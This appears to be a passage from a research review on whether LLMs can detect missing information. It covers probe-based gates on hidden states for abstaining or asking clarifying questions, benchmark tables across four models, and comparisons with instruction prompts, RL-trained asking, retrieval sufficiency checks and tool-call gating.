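Kamiński and colleagues tested the gate with four models on 2,368 separate questions about maths, passages and things nobody knows, half of them answerable. For each kind of question, they used a probe trained only on the other kinds. When the gate fired, the system replaced the model's reply with a fixed abstention. The table shows how often each system correctly answered an answerable question or declined an unanswerable one.

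| Model | No gate | Gate | One-line instruction to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.8% | 58.9% | 63.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 37.8% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 42.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 31.5% | 51.5% | 58.2% |

The gate scored 15 to 21 percentage points higher than unaided answering but 5 to 9 points lower than the instruction. The gain over unaided answering is less impressive than it looks, because a system that declined every question would score 50%. With Qwen3.5-9B, the gate abstained on 86% of the unanswerable questions but also on 64% of the answerable ones.

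The main problem was that the threshold didn't carry over to new datasets. Suppose solvable problems in the training data score about 0 and underdetermined ones about 2, so the threshold is set at 1. If a new dataset's style adds 3 to every score, the ranking is as good as before, but the gate fires on every question. If the style subtracts 3, the gate never fires. Something like this happened with Qwen3.5-9B and Granite 4.1 8B. The gate fired on 94% to 99% of the maths questions and none of the SQuAD questions, even though the scores usually ranked questions within each dataset better than chance.

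The best single threshold for all the questions gave 60.3% for Qwen and 54.9% for Granite, still below the results from the instruction. The maths questions needed a higher threshold and the SQuAD questions a lower one. Developers could set separate thresholds using labelled examples from each new kind of question, but how well the signal ranks the questions would still limit the result.

### When facts arrive one at a time

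In a conversation, the gate has to detect when the user has given enough information to solve the problem. A user might give the ticket prices, then the number of tickets, and only then the takings. The model should keep asking until it has the takings.

Kamiński and colleagues tested whether probes trained on single questions could detect when a conversation had provided enough information, using their set of 423 conversations that reveal one fact per turn. In three of the four models, probes on the middle and late layers had AUROCs of only 0.20 to 0.55. The first one or two layers gave the best results, at 0.77 to 0.85. The probes classified the information as sufficient one to two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations, so a model that used them to decide when to ask would stop asking too soon.

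One reason may be that an unfinished conversation looks quite different from a finished question with a fact removed. The model's own replies also change its hidden states, and excluding those replies from the context raised Granite's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.829.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves did much better, with AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935. But the incomplete turns always come first, so a turn's position relative to the length of the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.934. To reduce this effect, Kamiński and colleagues compared conversations at the same turn number. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81 across turns 2 to 4, while a classifier using word counts from the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states therefore offered little or no advantage over the text for this task.

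They still built a gate from the conversation-trained probes and applied it only to conversations that the probe had not seen in training. When the gate fired, an added prompt made the model ask one question about the most important missing fact, and a simulated user replied. The table shows how often the conversation ended with a correct number, a working program or a sentence containing the required data.

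| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Instruction to ask when unsure | 75.9% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Restate all the user's turns before answering | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Probe gate | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Gate given the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Random gate, firing equally often | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
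| Gate that asks until the script ends | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |

A fact was still missing in 74% to 88% of the cases where the probe gate fired, compared with 54% to 58% for the random gate. But the probe gate clearly improved on unaided answering only in Granite and Gemma, and it made Qwen worse. Restating the user's turns matched or beat the probe gate in every model, and beat it by 14 points in Qwen and Granite.

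The cost-based threshold didn't help either. It lowered Gemma's success rate from 58.4% to 40.7% and changed the other models' results by less than 3 percentage points.

### Why better detection would add little here

Replacing the probe with the true labels raised success by at most 8 percentage points. The probe missed 10% to 32% of the incomplete turns, and these misses caused most of the premature answers. But conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, because the model revised its answer when the remaining facts arrived.

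In the conversation about Maria's muffins, with Qwen3.5-9B, the gate's estimate that a fact was missing started at 99.5% and fell to 79.3% after the second fact, so the model asked a question both times. After the third fact, the estimate was 34.5%, and the model answered $144. Maria then mentioned giving away a quarter of the muffins, and the model corrected its answer to $108. The estimate was then 40.3%, higher than when the donation was still missing, so any threshold low enough to make the model ask about the donation would also have made it ask a needless question afterward.

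Failing to notice missing information does little harm in this experiment because the user eventually reveals every fact the model needs, even if the model doesn't ask. Detection could matter much more with a user who forgot to mention the theatre's takings and might accept an answer of 50 and leave.

For Qwen, even a gate with perfect labels did worse than no gate, so the interruptions themselves must have done some harm. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining limit is mostly how models use clarifications. The best gate for every model kept asking until the script ended, although this meant waiting for facts labeled optional. Those facts may have helped confirm the right interpretation. This gate isn't practical, however, because it requires knowing how many facts the user has left, and the success score doesn't penalize needless questions.

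The simulated user also makes asking easier than it would be in practice. A language model selects the unrevealed fact that best answers the question, and the user sends that fact word for word. If the question is too general, the user sends the next fact in the script. One person checked 60 exchanges and judged 56 correct. This user never misunderstands a question, misremembers a number or gives up. With a less helpful user who only followed the script, the gate's success rate was about 10 points lower for Qwen, at 59.6%, and about 19 points lower for Granite, at 49.2%.

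### Training models to ask

The strongest recent results on asking come from training the model itself. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues examined 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of those cases.

Researchers trained a model to ask by removing information from complete queries, so they knew what was missing. At each point in a practice conversation, another language model proposed several questions and a simulated user answered them. Each question's reward depended on the facts it obtained immediately and the quality of the final answers it could lead to. Training made higher-scoring questions more likely. The trained version of Qwen3.5-27B obtained missing information on more than 88% of vague queries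 without asking too often about complete ones.

The method doesn't read hidden states. The vaguest queries keep only a phrase of roughly 5 to 10 tokens, such as "Help me work on this article", and a model could recognise many of these by their length. So the method's high score doesn't show that the model can detect a subtle gap.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* covers a problem much closer to the missing takings. Its training set contains 120,000 altered reasoning problems, and its rewards distinguish five kinds of reply. Applied to the ticket problem without the takings, they would be:

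| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| How much did the tickets bring in? | 1.0 |
| (T − 500)/3, where T is the takings | 0.6 |
| There is not enough information | 0.3 |
| 50, assuming that half were adults | −0.3 |
| 50 | −1.0 |

The formula is a useful alternative to asking because a user who knows the takings can finish the calculation. On the paper's own benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 after this training, compared with 48.7 after training to say "I don't know" and 8.7 after training only on answerable problems. Some advantage is expected because the benchmark uses the same preferences as the reward. On complete GSM8K problems, the model's accuracy was 91.5% after this training, compared with 93.9% after training only on answerable problems. The model learned to abstain early in training, and learned to ask and give formulas more slowly.

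Asking about most ambiguous questions isn't enough if the model also asks about many clear ones. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that asked about 87% of ambiguous financial questions and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous, so about three in five of the model's requests would be needless. If asking always prevents an error on an ambiguous question, the model's policy is better than never asking only when W is more than about 1.6 times Q.

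Their reward measures how much a user's reply increases the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. This signal comes from the model's output probabilities and is available only during training because it requires the correct answer.

Training can also improve how models handle facts that arrive gradually. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for solving problems once all the facts had arrived and for abstaining when some were still missing. After training, Qwen3-8B retained 75.1% of the accuracy it had when given all the facts at once, up from 62.6%, and its rate of correct abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

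In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, raising the share of incomplete conversations in the training data from 10% to 50% increased abstention from 68.4% to 92.8% but cut retained accuracy from 71.9% to 27.4%. Rewarding only correct answers still raised retained accuracy from 58.8% to 64.3%, so part of the benefit came from practice with conversations rather than from learning to abstain.

None of these systems uses a separate probe to decide when to ask, so the trained models must make that decision from their own hidden states. Training may make the reply depend on a missing-fact signal the model already had, or it may create a new one. Comparing probes before and after training, while controlling for wording, would help show which of these happens.

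### Checking retrieved documents

A retrieval system searches for documents before the model answers, so it can search again if information is missing. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues call the documents sufficient if they support a definite, plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient with the added fact that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

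Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether documents contained enough information to answer a question, giving it one worked example. Its judgements matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. This check uses only text and doesn't require the correct answer.

But abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would discard many correct answers. The main models in the study were right in 35% to 62% of those cases, often because they already knew the answer or guessed it. If r is the chance of being right despite insufficient documents, the threshold for asking becomes Q/(Q + (1 − r)W). With W = 9 and Q = 1, increasing r from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.18.

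Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's stated confidence. This raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the models answered. For Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, however, the combination did no better than confidence alone.

More recent systems train a model to judge whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. *S2G-RAG* (2026) also trains it to list any missing information, which can guide the next search. *TRIO* (2026) instead samples 16 answers and labels the documents sufficient if all are right and insufficient if all are wrong. These labels depend partly on the ability of the model that answers, since it could fail even when the documents contain everything it needs.

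Some retrieval systems use internal signals. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (2025), a survey, describes one, CtrlA, that probes a model's hidden states to decide when to search for outside information. That decision may have more to do with gaps in the model's knowledge than with whether a particular set of facts determines the answer.

### Where a probe gate has worked

Probe gates have succeeded most clearly at deciding when a model should use tools such as calculators and search. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues made models answer without tools, then labelled a tool necessary if the model failed. Probes at the last prompt token predicted these labels with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. The gate then started the model's reply with a sentence stating either that the model needed a tool or that it could solve the task directly.

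This reduced tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy, while the best prompting method with similar accuracy reduced tool calls by only 4.2%. An internal signal can therefore be useful in practice, but the probe was predicting the model's own failures, which may come from difficult arithmetic or lack of knowledge rather than from an underdetermined problem. Its threshold was also easier to set than that of the single-question gate of Kamiński and colleagues, because its training and test tasks came from the same set of environments.

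Being able to predict a model's failure doesn't always make it possible to prevent it. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a probe to decide when a model should pause its reasoning and ask a "teacher" a question. The probe predicted correctness reasonably well, but the interventions made correct solutions wrong as often as they fixed wrong ones. In most of the tests, the teacher was another copy of the same model with the same information, so it had no missing fact to supply.

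Wang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins propose a probe-guided system for maths questions that don't contain enough information to solve, but their project page gives no results for the quality of the final answers. A useful test would give the user a fact that the model receives only if it asks, penalize needless questions, and set the threshold for asking on similar problems. It would compare the probe with a text-based judge and a model trained to ask, allowing each the same number of questions.
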